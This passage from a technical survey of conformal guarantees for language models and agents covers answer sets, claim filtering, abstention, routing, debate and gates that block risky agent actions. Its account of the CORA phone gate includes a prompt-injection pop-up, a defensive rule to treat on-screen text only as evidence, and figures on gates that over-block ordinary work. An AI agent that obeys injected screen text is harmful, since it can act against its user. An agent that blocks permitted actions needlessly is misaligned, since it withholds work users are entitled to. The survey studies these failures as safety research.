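The quality estimate can be the model's probability for the answer, adjusted for length. Confidence in the set can be the highest quality estimate in it, the sum of the estimates, or the number of answers sampled so far.

Suppose each draw is independently acceptable with a known probability of 0.3. The probability that every draw fails is 0.7⁶, or about 11.8%, after six draws and about 8.2% after seven, so the program can stop at seven draws for α = 0.10. With a real model, the probability of an acceptable draw is unknown and differs between prompts, and the draws may not be independent, because a model that misreads a prompt once will often misread it again. The program therefore needs calibration data to set the stopping rule.

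The calibration set consists of past prompts and a rule that marks any answer to them as acceptable or not. The loss is 1 if the final set contains no acceptable answer. Quach and colleagues use Learn Then Test because they need to set three thresholds at once. Their p-value for a setting is the exact binomial probability of seeing that many failures or fewer if the true failure rate were α. With 500 prompts, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, a setting tested on its own passes with up to 38 failures. From the settings that pass, they pick one that gives small sets and wastes few draws. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration set, the set generated for a new prompt then contains an acceptable answer with probability at least 1−α.

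The cap on draws limits how small α can be. If the model produces nothing acceptable in 20 draws for 15% of prompts, no setting can bring the failure rate below 15%. For an α below 15%, the tests will usually certify no setting, and the program abstains.

Quach and colleagues tested this method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, using models that are now outdated (a small GPT-2, T5-XL and LLaMA-13B). The share of sets without an acceptable answer, averaged over 100 trials, never exceeded the target. On trivia, stopping based on the quality of the answers produced sets that were, averaged over targets, less than half as large as those produced by stopping after a fixed number of draws. Set sizes were closer for the longer texts, but stopping based on the best answer's quality still wasted fewer draws.

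These tests used narrow rules to decide whether an output was "acceptable", and the guarantee is only as good as those rules. A news summary passed if its word overlap with a human summary reached a fixed score, so a summary with one wrong name could easily pass. An X-ray report passed if another program extracted the same 14 findings from it as from the radiologist's report.

### Deleting doubtful claims

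A report that fails as a whole can still contain correct sentences. Quach and colleagues therefore added a second procedure, which collects the sentences from all the draws and keeps those above a calibrated confidence threshold. It guarantees that, again with probability at least 1−α, all the sentences it keeps are correct.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply the same idea to a single answer. Their method, conformal factuality, splits the answer into claims, has a language model rate its confidence in each, and deletes the claims with low ratings. Suppose the payment assistant writes this summary for the bookkeeper, with (invented) confidence ratings:

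- Invoice 118 is for Meyer's June job: 0.97
- The invoice is for 1,240 euros: 0.92
- The firm has not paid it yet: 0.81
- Meyer gives a 2% discount for payment within ten days: 0.64
- Meyer changed its bank account in May: 0.38

To find the threshold, the bookkeeper takes 99 past summaries and marks every claim as true or false. For each summary, the program records the highest confidence that any false claim received, or 0 if all claims were true. With α = 0.10, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these 99 numbers. If this is 0.75, the filter keeps only the claims rated above it, which are the invoice's purpose, amount and unpaid status.

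The rank argument applies without change. The filtered summary contains a false claim exactly when the new summary's highest-rated false claim lies above the threshold, and under exchangeability that happens in at most 10% of cases. This guarantee covers whole summaries, so it is stricter than a 10% error rate among claims. If three claims remained and each had an independent 10% chance of being false, all three would be true in only 73% of summaries.

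The guarantee does not limit what the filter may delete. Suppose the discount was invented but Meyer did change banks, and the filter deleted both claims. The filtered summary is wholly true, but an agent that acts on it sends 1,240 euros to the old account. An empty summary also counts as wholly correct, so a filter with poor confidence ratings can meet any target by deleting nearly everything.

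Deleting claims also leaves gaps in the text. In the preprint *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) point out that Mohri and Hashimoto use a language model to make the remaining claims readable again. That model can add new false claims after filtering.

### When one step rests on another

The claims about invoice 118 can stand separately. A calculation can't be taken apart in this way:

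- Meyer charges 80 euros an hour: 0.95
- Meyer worked 20 hours in June: 0.55
- So the labour cost is 1,600 euros: 0.93
- The firm has paid a deposit of 400 euros: 0.90
- So 1,200 euros are still due: 0.92

At a threshold of 0.75, the filter deletes only the number of hours. If the 20 hours are right, the remaining claims are true, but the bookkeeper can no longer check the labour cost. If Meyer worked only 15 hours, both totals are false. They still have high ratings because the arithmetic is correct given 20 hours.

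The result depends on how the bookkeeper labelled the calibration cases. If she marked such totals as false, many summaries will have false claims rated above 0.9, so the threshold will rise and the filter will delete most claims in every summary. If she marked a step as correct whenever it followed from the one before, the guarantee covers only that kind of correctness, and the false totals stay in the summaries.

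Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, address this problem by filtering claims with a graph that shows which claims depend on which. A claim may stay only if the claims that support it stay too. In the example, deleting the hours also removes the labour cost and the balance, leaving the hourly rate and the deposit. The remaining claims are coherent, but the bookkeeper can no longer tell from them what to pay. The rank argument still holds as long as making the threshold stricter never adds a claim.

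Another response is to keep only the steps before the first doubtful one. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026), also a preprint, does this with a method called CROP. A separate scorer gives each step a risk score, and CROP returns the longest run of steps from the start whose scores are all at or below a threshold. The loss is 1 if that run contains a step that annotators marked as an error. Raising the threshold can lengthen the run but never removes a step, so the loss is monotone and conformal risk control applies.

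Campos and colleagues warn that exchangeability is unrealistic for much language generation, because each piece of text depends on what came before it. CROP avoids this problem by treating a whole trace as one case, so the steps within a trace can depend on one another in any way, as long as the traces themselves are exchangeable.

One of Cheung and colleagues' examples shows the benefit of stopping at the first step whose risk score exceeds the threshold. A boy has 30 fire cards, 20 grass cards and 40 water cards. He loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the model must find what percentage of his cards are now water cards. It correctly computes 90 cards at the start and 32 remaining water cards, but then adds 14 to 90 to get 104, without subtracting the 8 lost cards, and ends with 31% instead of 33%. The false total has a risk score of 0.473, above the calibrated threshold of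 0.156, so CROP stops before that step. The last four steps all score below 0.05, so a filter that judged each step separately at the 0.156 threshold would have kept the wrong final answer.

The risk scores mean little before calibration. On a set of pure arithmetic problems, for example, the calibrated threshold was 0.995, so CROP kept correct steps with risk scores above 0.9.

Cheung and colleagues compared CROP with a rule that keeps either the whole trace or none of it, calibrated to the same 5% risk. On arithmetic, CROP kept 97.2% of steps, compared with 95.8% for the all-or-nothing rule. On grade-school word problems, the figures were 81.6% and 77.9%, with overlapping error margins. The gains are small because most of the traces contained no errors.

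Another test gave the certified prefix to a second model to finish. In five of eight combinations of model and dataset, the final answer was more accurate with CROP's prefix than with the best alternative input. In the other three, accuracy was about a point lower. For a small DeepSeek model on arithmetic, accuracy was 85.0% with the prefix and 78.8% with the all-or-nothing rule. On traces that contained an error, the second model did about 20 points better with the prefix than with the full trace, provided CROP had stopped at or before the first error. When CROP kept an error, as α sometimes permits, the second model did 20 points worse than if it had received only the question.

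### Whole answers or none

Emmenegger and colleagues filter whole answers instead of editing them. Their method draws 20 complete answers, and another language model rates each claim, assuming the earlier claims are true. The answer's score is the product of these ratings. If the ratings for Meyer's bill were of this kind, the product would be 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.93 × 0.90 × 0.92, or about 0.40, so the doubtful number of hours lowers the score of the whole answer. The program discards answers that score below a threshold and picks at random from the rest. The pool always includes an abstention, such as "I don't know", which counts as correct.

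In the experiments, abstention had a weight of 0.1 and each of the 20 answers had a weight of 0.045. Suppose five answers pass the threshold and one contains a false claim. The total weight is then 0.1 + 5 × 0.045 = 0.325, so the program has a 31% chance of abstaining, a 55% chance of giving a true answer and a 14% chance of giving a false one. If no answer passes, it always abstains.

This loss is not monotone, because a slightly stricter threshold that removes one of the four true answers raises the chance of a false one from 14% to 16%. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore apply the simple fix for non-monotone losses, which replaces the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. They report that this makes the method only slightly more cautious in practice. The finite-sample guarantee holds when the output is drawn from the pool of 20 answers plus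 the abstention. For other ways of sampling from the model's filtered distribution, they prove a guarantee only in the limit of many calibration draws per prompt.

They tested the method on biographies of 682 people and on 500 mathematics problems, using Llama 3.3 70B to generate the text, and compared it with their own simplified version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter. Both methods met their targets. On mathematics, the filter left solutions incomplete at very high rates once the factuality target reached 60%. The new method abstained more often, but the solutions it gave were more often complete as the target rose.

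On the biographies, the new method's non-abstaining answers lost less quality at strict targets, but the filter scored higher when abstentions were included, because the judge, GPT-5.4, rated a heavily cut biography above a refusal. GPT-5.4 had also decided which claims were true. Emmenegger and colleagues acknowledge that human readers might value refusals differently.

If the threshold only determines whether a model answers or declines, the method is called conformal abstention. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. In its simplest form, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. If the calibration set has 199 questions and α is 0.05, conformal risk control accepts a threshold that gives up to nine wrong answers. The 5% applies to all questions, including those the model declined, so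 a threshold is acceptable even if the model answered only 90 of the 199 questions and got nine of those, or one in ten, wrong. Rules that execute or block an agent's proposed action use the same calculation.

### A certificate from fifty judgments

All these methods need labelled cases, and many need the model's probabilities or a second model's ratings. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) proposes a much less demanding method. It samples ten answers to each question from a system, groups those that mean the same, and ranks the groups by frequency. A person then checks the most frequent answer to each of n randomly chosen questions, where n is 50 to 100. The "reliability level" is the number of right answers divided by n+1. If 46 of 50 are right, the level is 46/51, or 90.2%.

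Repeated sampling removes some random slips but not systematic errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, that answer is even more likely to be the most frequent one in a hundred attempts than in ten. Mouzouni acknowledges this and relies on the human checks to reveal such errors, which show up as a lower level.

As in all conformal prediction, the guarantee allows the questions to follow a distribution of any shape, but its proof assumes that calibration and future questions are exchangeable. Mouzouni's preprint introduces the guarantee as one that "requires no assumptions about the data distribution". Mouzouni later names the exchangeability assumption and lists ways in which it fails, such as hand-picked benchmark questions and updates to the model. Fifty checks on routine invoices therefore give no guarantee about a month of disputed ones. Reweighting the old cases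 can correct for some of these shifts if the operator knows how the questions have changed.

The coverage theorem assumes that α is fixed in advance, but the reliability level is calculated from the calibration data. Averaged over many calibration sets, the level is slightly below the true accuracy of the most frequent answer, but it can easily be too high for any one set. Suppose the true accuracy is exactly 90% and the person checks 50 independent questions. There is about a 43% chance that at least 46 answers are right, which gives a reliability level of at least 90.2% and so overstates the accuracy. With 46 right answers, a lower bound that holds with 95% confidence is about 83%.

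Mouzouni's benchmark tests used 82 to 500 calibration questions instead of 50. GPT-4.1's reliability level was 94.6% on grade-school mathematics and 69.9% on programming tasks. Mouzouni also tested prediction sets, which contain the most frequent answers down to a calibrated rank, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage exceeded the target on mathematics (95.6%) and a test of common misconceptions (97.6%), but fell short on a general knowledge test (83.8%), film recommendations (79.2%) and programming (70.7%).

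Mouzouni attributes these shortfalls to questions that the model never answered correctly in 20 attempts, which made up 26.8% of the programming tasks. No set built from the model's answers can cover such a question. However, the preprint also presents a theorem that coverage holds for any agent, however bad. In such cases the theorem requires an infinite threshold, meaning a set of all possible answers, but the program returned a set of at most two. It should have reported that no set reaches 90%, as Quach and colleagues' procedure does when no setting passes. The figures for the general knowledge test are also hard to reconcile with another part of the preprint, which gives about 98% coverage for the same model and target.

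A reliability level is still useful for comparing systems on one's own questions, if the operator treats it as an estimate with a wide margin of error. It provides little evidence about agents in the sense used here, because all the experiments used single questions, and Mouzouni leaves interactions over several turns to future work.

### Three plans, one of them right

These methods share a vocabulary and a symbol α, and it is easy to take one guarantee for another.

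| What holds with probability at least 1−α | Methods | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The set contains an acceptable answer | Quach and colleagues' sampling | Every other answer in the set is bad |
| Everything kept is true | Conformal and coherent factuality, CROP | The claim that mattered is missing |
| The one answer returned is right, or the system abstains | Posterior sampling, conformal abstention | The system rarely answers, or is often wrong when it does |

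Suppose the firm asks an agent to move its supplier records to a new accounting program, and the wrapper, calibrated to α = 0.10, returns three plans:

- Copy the records, compare the totals, then delete the old file.
- Delete the old file, then restore the records from last month's backup.
- Copy the records but mark every invoice as unpaid.

The set counts as a success under the guarantee because it contains the copy-and-compare plan. Quach and colleagues give a similar example, in which two of three sampled X-ray reports describe findings that aren't there and the third makes the set valid.

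If the agent's sets usually look like this and it picks one of the three plans at random, it succeeds in about 0.9 × 1/3, or 30%, of cases. Picking the plan with the highest score may do better, but isn't guaranteed to. If the model always gave the highest score to the plan that begins by deleting the old file, the agent would never succeed, even with 90% coverage. When an agent chooses by itself, coverage limits how often it can succeed but doesn't guarantee a minimum success rate. A smaller α raises that limit, but also tends to add more bad plans to the set.

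As with the payment assistant and KnowNo, the agent can still act alone when the set contains exactly one plan and escalate all other cases. This keeps the rate at which it carries out bad plans unchecked at or below α.

When the set contains several plans, a check outside the wrapper has to identify the good one. This can be a test suite for code, or a trial run on a copy for the supplier records. A larger set can greatly increase the risk that the agent carries out a bad plan. Suppose the check wrongly approves 5% of bad plans, independently of one another, and the agent carries out the first plan that passes. If two bad plans come before the good one, the agent carries out a bad plan in 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, of cases. With nine bad plans before it, this rises to 37%, even though both sets satisfy the same coverage guarantee.

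## Deciding whether a proposed action may be executed

Many agents propose one action at a time, such as tapping "Send" or paying Meyer, instead of a set of plans. A gate is a wrapper that allows or blocks each action based on a risk model's score, like the earlier cutoff for the payment assistant.

A gate calibrated on harm can correctly allow a proposed action even when the prediction set omits the right one. Suppose the payment assistant should pay invoice 118 but proposes to open the firm's calendar. A prediction set that contains only "open the calendar" counts as an error, because the right action is missing. The gate should still let the assistant open the calendar, because doing so causes no harm.

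The two methods also need different labels. For a prediction set, the bookkeeper records the right action in each calibration case. For a gate, she only has to judge whether the agent's proposed action would have done harm, which is often easier. But a gate is less helpful afterwards because it only holds back a payment, whereas a prediction set with two invoices shows her which ones to choose between.

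### A risk model for taps on a phone

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026, preprint) describes a gate for agents that operate phone apps by tapping, typing and swiping. Its risk model takes the user's goal, the current screen, the recent steps and the proposed action, and returns a score s between 0 and 1. It needs the action as well as the screen because the same screen can contain both "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer". The model is a vision-language model with an extra output layer, trained on 1,588 labelled steps. Harmful steps had three times the weight of harmless ones in training because they are so rare that a model could otherwise do well by rating everything as safe.

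Each calibration step has a label ℓ, which is 1 if executing the action would be harmful and 0 otherwise. The loss at a threshold τ is

L(τ) = ℓ if s ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

Feng and colleagues choose the largest τ for which

(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n+1) ≤ α

This is conformal risk control with a maximum loss of 1, except that a higher τ means less caution. With 1,075 calibration steps and α = 0.05, the losses can total at most 52, so τ is set just below the 53rd-lowest score among the harmful steps. If the next step is exchangeable with the calibration steps, the probability that the agent proposes a harmful action and the gate lets it through is at most 5%. This 5% is a share of all proposed actions, including those the gate stops.

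A second model, the Diagnostician, handles the stopped actions. It writes a short explanation, classifies the risk and chooses a response:

- If the user's goal is itself harmful, such as stealing a password file, the agent should abort.
- If text on the screen tries to redirect the agent (a prompt injection), the agent should ask the user to confirm.
- If the goal is harmless but the agent has made a mistake, such as choosing the wrong recipient, it should reflect and propose something else.

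Both models receive the user's goal in a separate field, which is frozen after any initial clarification, and have instructions to treat all text on the screen only as evidence. Suppose a user wants the cheapest daytime flight from Paris to Malmö, and a pop-up claims that the user's account is in danger and offers a link. The risk model should still judge each tap against the goal of booking that flight. At a fixed threshold of 0.7, the agent executed harmful actions in 1.30% of steps with the frozen goal and in 5.58% without it. Freezing the goal does not help when the user's own request is harmful, and a model can still fail to follow the instruction about on-screen text.

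### What the phone experiments test

Feng and colleagues also built a benchmark called Phone-Harm, with 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks written by people. The harmful ones cover 29 apps and are split equally between harmful goals, injections and agent mistakes. These are some of the results on the harmful tasks, in per cent:

| Method | Harm rate | "Goal achievement" | "Over-intervention" |
|---|---|---|---|
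| AutoGLM, no gate | 3.58 | 44.44 | 1.58 |
| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 24.37 | 47.47 | 46.15 |
| AutoGLM with a second model as critic | 4.30 | 46.46 | 3.85 |
| GPT-5 mini, no gate | 0.40 | 37.50 | 0.80 |
| CORA | 4.37 | 79.80 | 19.23 |

Two of these names are misleading. According to the preprint's appendix, "goal achievement" is the share of steps that the agent executed, whether or not it finished the task. "Over-intervention" is the share of steps sent to the Diagnostician, including those that should have been sent, so the 19.23% rate on harmful tasks is not necessarily too high. The very low rate on harmless tasks, 0.42%, is a better measure of needless interruption.

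AutoGLM, the phone agent that CORA builds on, had a lower harm rate without the gate (3.58%) than CORA had with it (4.37%). A gate can only block proposed actions, so it cannot raise the harm rate on identical steps, and the two runs must have differed. One likely reason for CORA's higher rate is that it executed a much larger share of steps, which gave it more opportunities to do harm. Among executed steps alone, the reported harm rate was 5.34% for CORA and 6.42% for AutoGLM.

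Even this small advantage is doubtful, because some of the published figures contradict the definitions. For GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the keyword rules, the harm rate among executed steps is lower than the rate among all steps. This is impossible, because both rates divide the same number of harmful actions by a number of steps, and there cannot be more executed steps than total steps. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence that the gate makes AutoGLM safer.

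Feng and colleagues deliberately wrote Phone-Harm independently of the calibration data, to see how well the gate works on unfamiliar tasks. This is a sensible test of the risk model, but it removes the exchangeability on which the conformal guarantee depends, so the 4.37% harm rate can neither confirm nor refute that guarantee. They also don't state α for these runs, so it is unclear whether the rate met the target.

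Feng and colleagues come closer to a test with an experiment on 1,075 steps from their own data. With a target rate of 5%, the calibrated threshold was 0.952. The gate allowed 967 actions, of which 26 were harmful, or 2.42% of all steps. The paper calls these steps both a "calibration pool" and a "holdout". If the threshold was computed on the same steps, the way it was chosen guarantees a rate below 5%.

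Another experiment at the same threshold included the Diagnostician's decisions. The share of executed steps was 93.30% (1,003 actions), and the harm rate was 5.67% (61 harmful actions), above the 5% target. If both experiments used the same 1,075 steps, the Diagnostician released 36 of the 108 actions that the gate had stopped, and 35 of those 36 were harmful.

The bound applies only to actions that the gate lets through. If a model or a person can later release a stopped action, any resulting harm is in addition to the harm the bound covers. An operator could include these releases in the calibration loss, which would stay monotone if the release decisions did not depend on the threshold. But even the strictest threshold might then miss the target.

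CORA's gate interrupted far more often on MobileRisk, an existing safety benchmark for phone agents. It caught 76.5% of harmful cases but also flagged 53.9% of safe ones, while the critic caught 28.6% of harmful cases and flagged 9.8% of safe ones. Feng and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that were justified. CORA scored 66.4 and the critic 19.1, but these scores are not comparable. The published rates imply that about half the cases were harmful in CORA's test, compared with about 5% in the critic's, and alarms are justified more often when harmful cases are common.

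A single limit for all actions can also hide where the harm occurs. A payment call has several fields, and a wrong account number does more damage than a wrong reference text. The preprint *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) uses the same kind of loss as CORA but applies it to each field of a tool call, with a separate threshold and α for each role a field can have. Each role then needs its own minimum number of labels. To certify a 1% limit for account numbers, the firm needs at least 99 labelled account fields, however many reference texts it has checked. The method pools high-risk roles that have too few labels.

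### Sending the decision to a stronger model

A threshold can also determine which model makes a decision, as in the wrapper that passes the main model's shortlist to a more cautious guardian. Overman and Bayati tested this on TruthfulQA, using 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The main model was the small GPT-4.1 nano, and the guardian was GPT-4.1. They defined the loss as 1 if GPT-4.1 would have answered correctly but the shortlist omitted the right answer. With α = 0.10, accuracy should therefore be at most ten percentage points lower, on average, than if GPT-4.1 answered every question.

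The experiment used 400 questions for calibration and the other 284 for testing, and was repeated 30 times. GPT-4.1 nano alone answered 55.9% correctly and GPT-4.1 alone 83.3%. With α = 0.10, the wrapper reached 76.6%, used GPT-4.1 for 62% of questions and cost about a third less than using GPT-4.1 for all of them. Choosing the model at random at the same average cost gave 73.5%. This 3.1-point gap was the wrapper's largest advantage over random choice, and at α = 0.25 random choice did slightly better. Letting GPT-4.1 choose from all four answers instead of the shortlist raised accuracy by a few points and cost about 10% more.

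In another experiment, the models had to choose between two replies to a prompt, one more helpful and the other safer. GPT-4.1 rated helpfulness, and the guardian was a fixed rule that chose the safer reply according to human labels. The average safety loss stayed within the limit at every α tested. But this guardian is always right about safety as the test measures it, so the result does not show how the wrapper performs with a guardian that makes mistakes.

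A router can choose a model before any model has answered. Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a question's text whether a cheap model would answer it acceptably. They set the classifier's threshold with the Clopper–Pearson method, which computes an exact upper confidence limit for a failure rate. Suppose a threshold fixed in advance sends 200 calibration questions to the cheap model, which fails on ten. The observed failure rate is 5%, but the upper limit with 95% confidence is about 8.4%. The threshold therefore passes if the allowed failure rate α is 0.10, but not if it is 0.08.

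This limit applies to the questions that the cheap model answers, so the router cannot meet it by sending many other questions to the expensive model. Uddin and Bauer tested the method on mathematics and general knowledge with Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4, two 2023 models whose costs differed by a factor of 24.5. The router met its targets within the allowed confidence for α from 0.05 to 0.50, but a threshold tuned on validation data exceeded the limit on mathematics.

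### When several models agree on a wrong answer

Some systems have several language models debate a question and act once they agree. Agreement can be misleading because models may adopt each other's mistakes. In the preprint *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated ten-option exam questions over four rounds. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, and in 23.9% of those cases they ended up unanimously choosing a wrong answer.

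The wrapper averages the models' stated probabilities for each option and applies split conformal prediction to the averages. As in KnowNo, the system acts alone only if the prediction set contains exactly one option, and otherwise asks a person.

After the last round, the models agreed on a wrong answer to 586 questions and on the right one to 3,434. With α = 0.05, several options remained in 81.9% of the wrong cases and 31.9% of the right ones, so a person would have reviewed them. These cases made up 39% of the agreed answers, and about seven in ten of them were right. Among the remaining agreed answers, about 4% were wrong, compared with 14.6% of all agreed answers.

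A much simpler rule did nearly as well. It escalated a case whenever the top option's average probability was below 0.95, which sent 79.4% of the wrong cases to the reviewer but only 26.8% of the right ones. Conformal prediction adds a coverage guarantee and a shortlist for the reviewer, but in this experiment it did not separate right from wrong answers any better.

Results varied widely between subjects. In law, an average of 6.9 of the ten options remained, and the wrapper escalated nearly everything, including 97.5% of wrong agreements and 95.9% of right ones. In mathematics, it escalated only 11.4% of the 35 wrong agreements. The models had agreed on the right answer in 93% of mathematics questions, so their top choice alone nearly met the 95% target and few escalations were needed to reach it.

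The guarantee applies to any single round chosen in advance, provided the debate works as it did in calibration. Wang and colleagues also tested a faster policy that acts as soon as a round leaves only one option. They make no guarantee for it, because each round is another chance for a wrong option to be the only one left. With four rounds and α = 0.05, the right option could be missing from at least one of the four sets in up to 20% of cases.

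Another preprint by many of the same researchers does allow for stopping in any round. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the system describes each debate by two numbers, the top option's average probability and its lead over the runner-up, and finds the past debates in the calibration set with the closest values. It takes the share of those debates that gave the right answer, subtracts one allowance for the differences between the debates and another for chance, and acts only if the result is high enough.

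The user's error level α has three parts:

α = δ + r + ε

Here δ is the risk that the calibration sample is unrepresentative, ε allows for information lost by reducing a debate to two numbers, and r is the error rate left for the decision itself. The preprint sets δ to 0.03 and ε to 0.02. With α = 0.15, this leaves r = 0.10, so the system needs a lower bound of at least 90% on the answer's reliability.

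With the largest neighbourhood, 512 past debates, the allowance for chance lowers the bound by 7.6 percentage points, so the bound would be only 92.4% even if all 512 answers were right. The system would therefore never act at any α below about 12.7%.

In the experiments, the error budget α ranged from 0.22 to 0.38 on the four larger datasets. On the ten-option exam questions, with α = 0.38, the system acted on 71.1% of questions, and 4.4% of all questions led to a wrong action. Conformal risk control acted on every question and was wrong on 20.1%. The preprint presents using less of the error budget as an advantage, but conformal risk control did not need to defer to stay within such a loose budget. When the researchers tuned two simpler rules to act as often as the system, the accuracy of the answers acted on differed by at most 1.6 points.

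The guarantee also requires large enough allowances for two things: differences between debates and lost information. Diagnostic tests can reveal a bad choice of allowances, but passing them does not prove that the allowances are large enough. The method's advantage is that it turns a declared error level into a stopping rule in advance, as long as those assumptions hold.

### A hand-off without an error bound

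*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, preprint, October 2026) uses a gate called STEPGATE to decide at each step whether a small local model should hand over to a stronger one. The small model proposes a tool call, and the gate estimates the probability that the call will fail, using signs such as missing fields, low token probabilities and disagreement between repeated proposals. The agent executes calls with a low estimate, checks or retries those in the middle, and passes the rest to the stronger model. Calls that change or delete data need a lower estimate to be executed.

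Younesi calibrated these estimates to match observed failure rates on average, so about one in ten calls with an estimate of 10% should fail. The calibration doesn't adjust for small samples, and Younesi states that it provides no finite-sample bound. In one test of 52 single calls, STEPGATE let two risky wrong calls through, or 3.8%. If those 52 calls had been the calibration set, conformal risk control would have accepted the setting only for α of at least 3/53, or 5.7%. An upper limit on the rate that holds with 95% confidence would be nearly 12%.

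In a test on 100 multi-step tasks, the local model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, completed 48% alone, and the stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B, completed 82%. STEPGATE completed 69% while handing 30% of the actions to the stronger model. Choosing the model once for the whole task completed 57% at the same hand-off rate, which supports deciding again after each tool result. Handing off random steps completed 60%, but the confidence interval for STEPGATE's nine-point advantage runs from −0.6 to 18.8 points, so Younesi treats that comparison as only suggestive.

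With a conformal threshold, the operator would have known how many failures to expect at a chosen cutoff, assuming exchangeable cases. The threshold would not have improved the ranking of the steps, because it uses the same risk estimates.

### The cost of stopping an action

A gate that blocks every action meets any limit α on the share of proposals that are both harmful and executed. Conformal risk control avoids unnecessary blocking by choosing the loosest threshold that meets the limit, but how many actions this lets through depends on how well the risk model's scores separate harmful actions from harmless ones. Suppose 8% of an agent's proposals are harmful and α is 0.01. If the scores are unrelated to harm, 8% of the actions that pass will be harmful, so the gate can let through at most about an eighth of all proposals. If the scores separate harmful from harmless actions perfectly,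 it can let through all the harmless ones, which make up 92% of proposals.

If only 0.5% of proposals are harmful, a gate with α = 0.01 can approve every proposal and still meet its target. A low harm rate is therefore hard to interpret without the harm rate before the gate and the share of harmless actions the gate blocks. GPT-5 mini had the lowest harm rate on Phone-Harm, but it executed the smallest share of steps, which Feng and colleagues attribute to excessive caution or stopping early.

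Interruptions also take time. CORA's average step took 21.4 seconds, compared with 20.5 for the phone agent alone, but a step that went to the Diagnostician took 34.1 seconds. If the agent then asks for confirmation, the user has to stop and read the screen. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a preprint on abstention in agents, argues for small, deliberate interruptions when there is real uncertainty, instead of full manual control.

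The preprint *READY or Not* (2026) evaluates the agent and its human reviewers as one system, because a deferral rate does not show what happens to the deferred cases. Suppose the payment gate lets harmful payments through in 1% of cases and stops them in another 7%. If the bookkeeper wrongly approves one in ten of the stopped payments, the total harm rate is 1.7%.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can do damage. If the payment assistant cancels the firm's old standing order for the rent and the gate then blocks the new one, the rent goes unpaid, although neither the cancellation nor the new order was a mistake. *Designing for Doubt* argues that abstention methods built for single steps do not transfer directly to agents, because a decision to stop must take into account what the agent has already done and cannot undo.

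The usual loss counts every stopped action as harmless, so it leaves out the damage caused by stopping an action. If the firm added that damage, the loss would no longer be monotone, and the standard guarantee would not hold.

*CASEL* (2026), another preprint, also measures harm from actions on which its system intervened. In one test, this harm was about half of the total, and the system's limit on harm from directly executed actions did not cover it. *CASEL* ranks actions by the probability of an error multiplied by the severity of its consequences. Averaged over different levels of automation, this ranking halved the harm per executed action compared with ranking by uncertainty alone. In a test where the user's intention was missing for 10% of actions, the system asked for clarification on 9.8% of all actions, and 94% of those questions were justified. Its main harm measure fell from 19.1%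 to 8.4%.

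## What the bounded error rate is a rate of

An operator who reads that a gate keeps harm below 1% still needs to know what the harmful actions are a percentage of. Take a month in which the payment assistant proposes 1,000 actions, of which 40 are harmful. The gate executes 200 and stops 800, and ten of the 200 executed actions are harmful. The same ten actions give three different rates:

| Rate | Definition | Value |
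|---|---|---|
| Joint rate | P(harmful and executed) | 10 of 1,000 proposals, 1% |
| Conditional rate | P(harmful, given executed) | 10 of 200 executions, 5% |
| Miss rate | P(executed, given harmful) | 10 of 40 harmful proposals, 25% |

Conformal risk control bounds the joint rate, the share of all proposed actions that are both executed and harmful, because it averages over all calibration cases and counts each stopped action as a loss of 0. The conditional rate, the share of executed actions that are harmful, equals the joint rate divided by the share of proposals that the gate executes. If the joint bound is 1% and the gate executes a fifth of proposals, up to 5% of executed actions may therefore be harmful without violating the bound.

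The firm can use the joint rate to budget for harmful payments, here about ten per 1,000 proposals. The bookkeeper can use the conditional rate to judge how far to trust an entry in the list of payments that went out.

The joint and conditional rates are easy to confuse. The phone gate CORA uses the joint loss, but Feng and colleagues write that a user who sets α = 0.01 ensures that "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". Autonomous actions are the ones the agent executes, so this is a claim about the conditional rate, which their theorem does not bound. In their test on a mix of harmful and harmless tasks, the joint rate was 2.19% and the conditional rate was 2.44%. The difference was small because the gate executed about 90% of steps, and it would be much larger for a gate that stops most proposals. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) likewise describes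 conformal risk control as a bound on the risk of the outputs that a system emits, which is a stronger guarantee than the original theorem gives.

### Bounding harm among executed actions

To keep the conditional rate at or below α, the operator needs

P(harmful and executed) ≤ α · P(executed)

The numerator and denominator of the conditional rate both change with the threshold, and the operator can only estimate them. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains that the conditional rate is harder to bound because its denominator is uncertain, and that standard risk control avoids this problem by bounding the joint rate.

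One can move everything to the left side and treat the difference as a loss. With α = 0.05, the loss is 0.95 for a harmful execution, −0.05 for a harmless one, and 0 for a stopped action. The average must not exceed zero, so the gate must allow at least 19 harmless executions for every harmful one. Because harmless executions have a negative loss, the loss is not monotone, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out for accepted answers. The standard proof therefore does not apply.

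Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, propose a simple rule for this loss. They sort the calibration answers from least to most doubtful and look for the largest number k for which the first k answers satisfy

errors + 1 ≤ α · k

With α = 0.05 and k = 200, this allows nine errors. The theorem states that, under exchangeability, the probability of an error in an accepted answer is then at most α.

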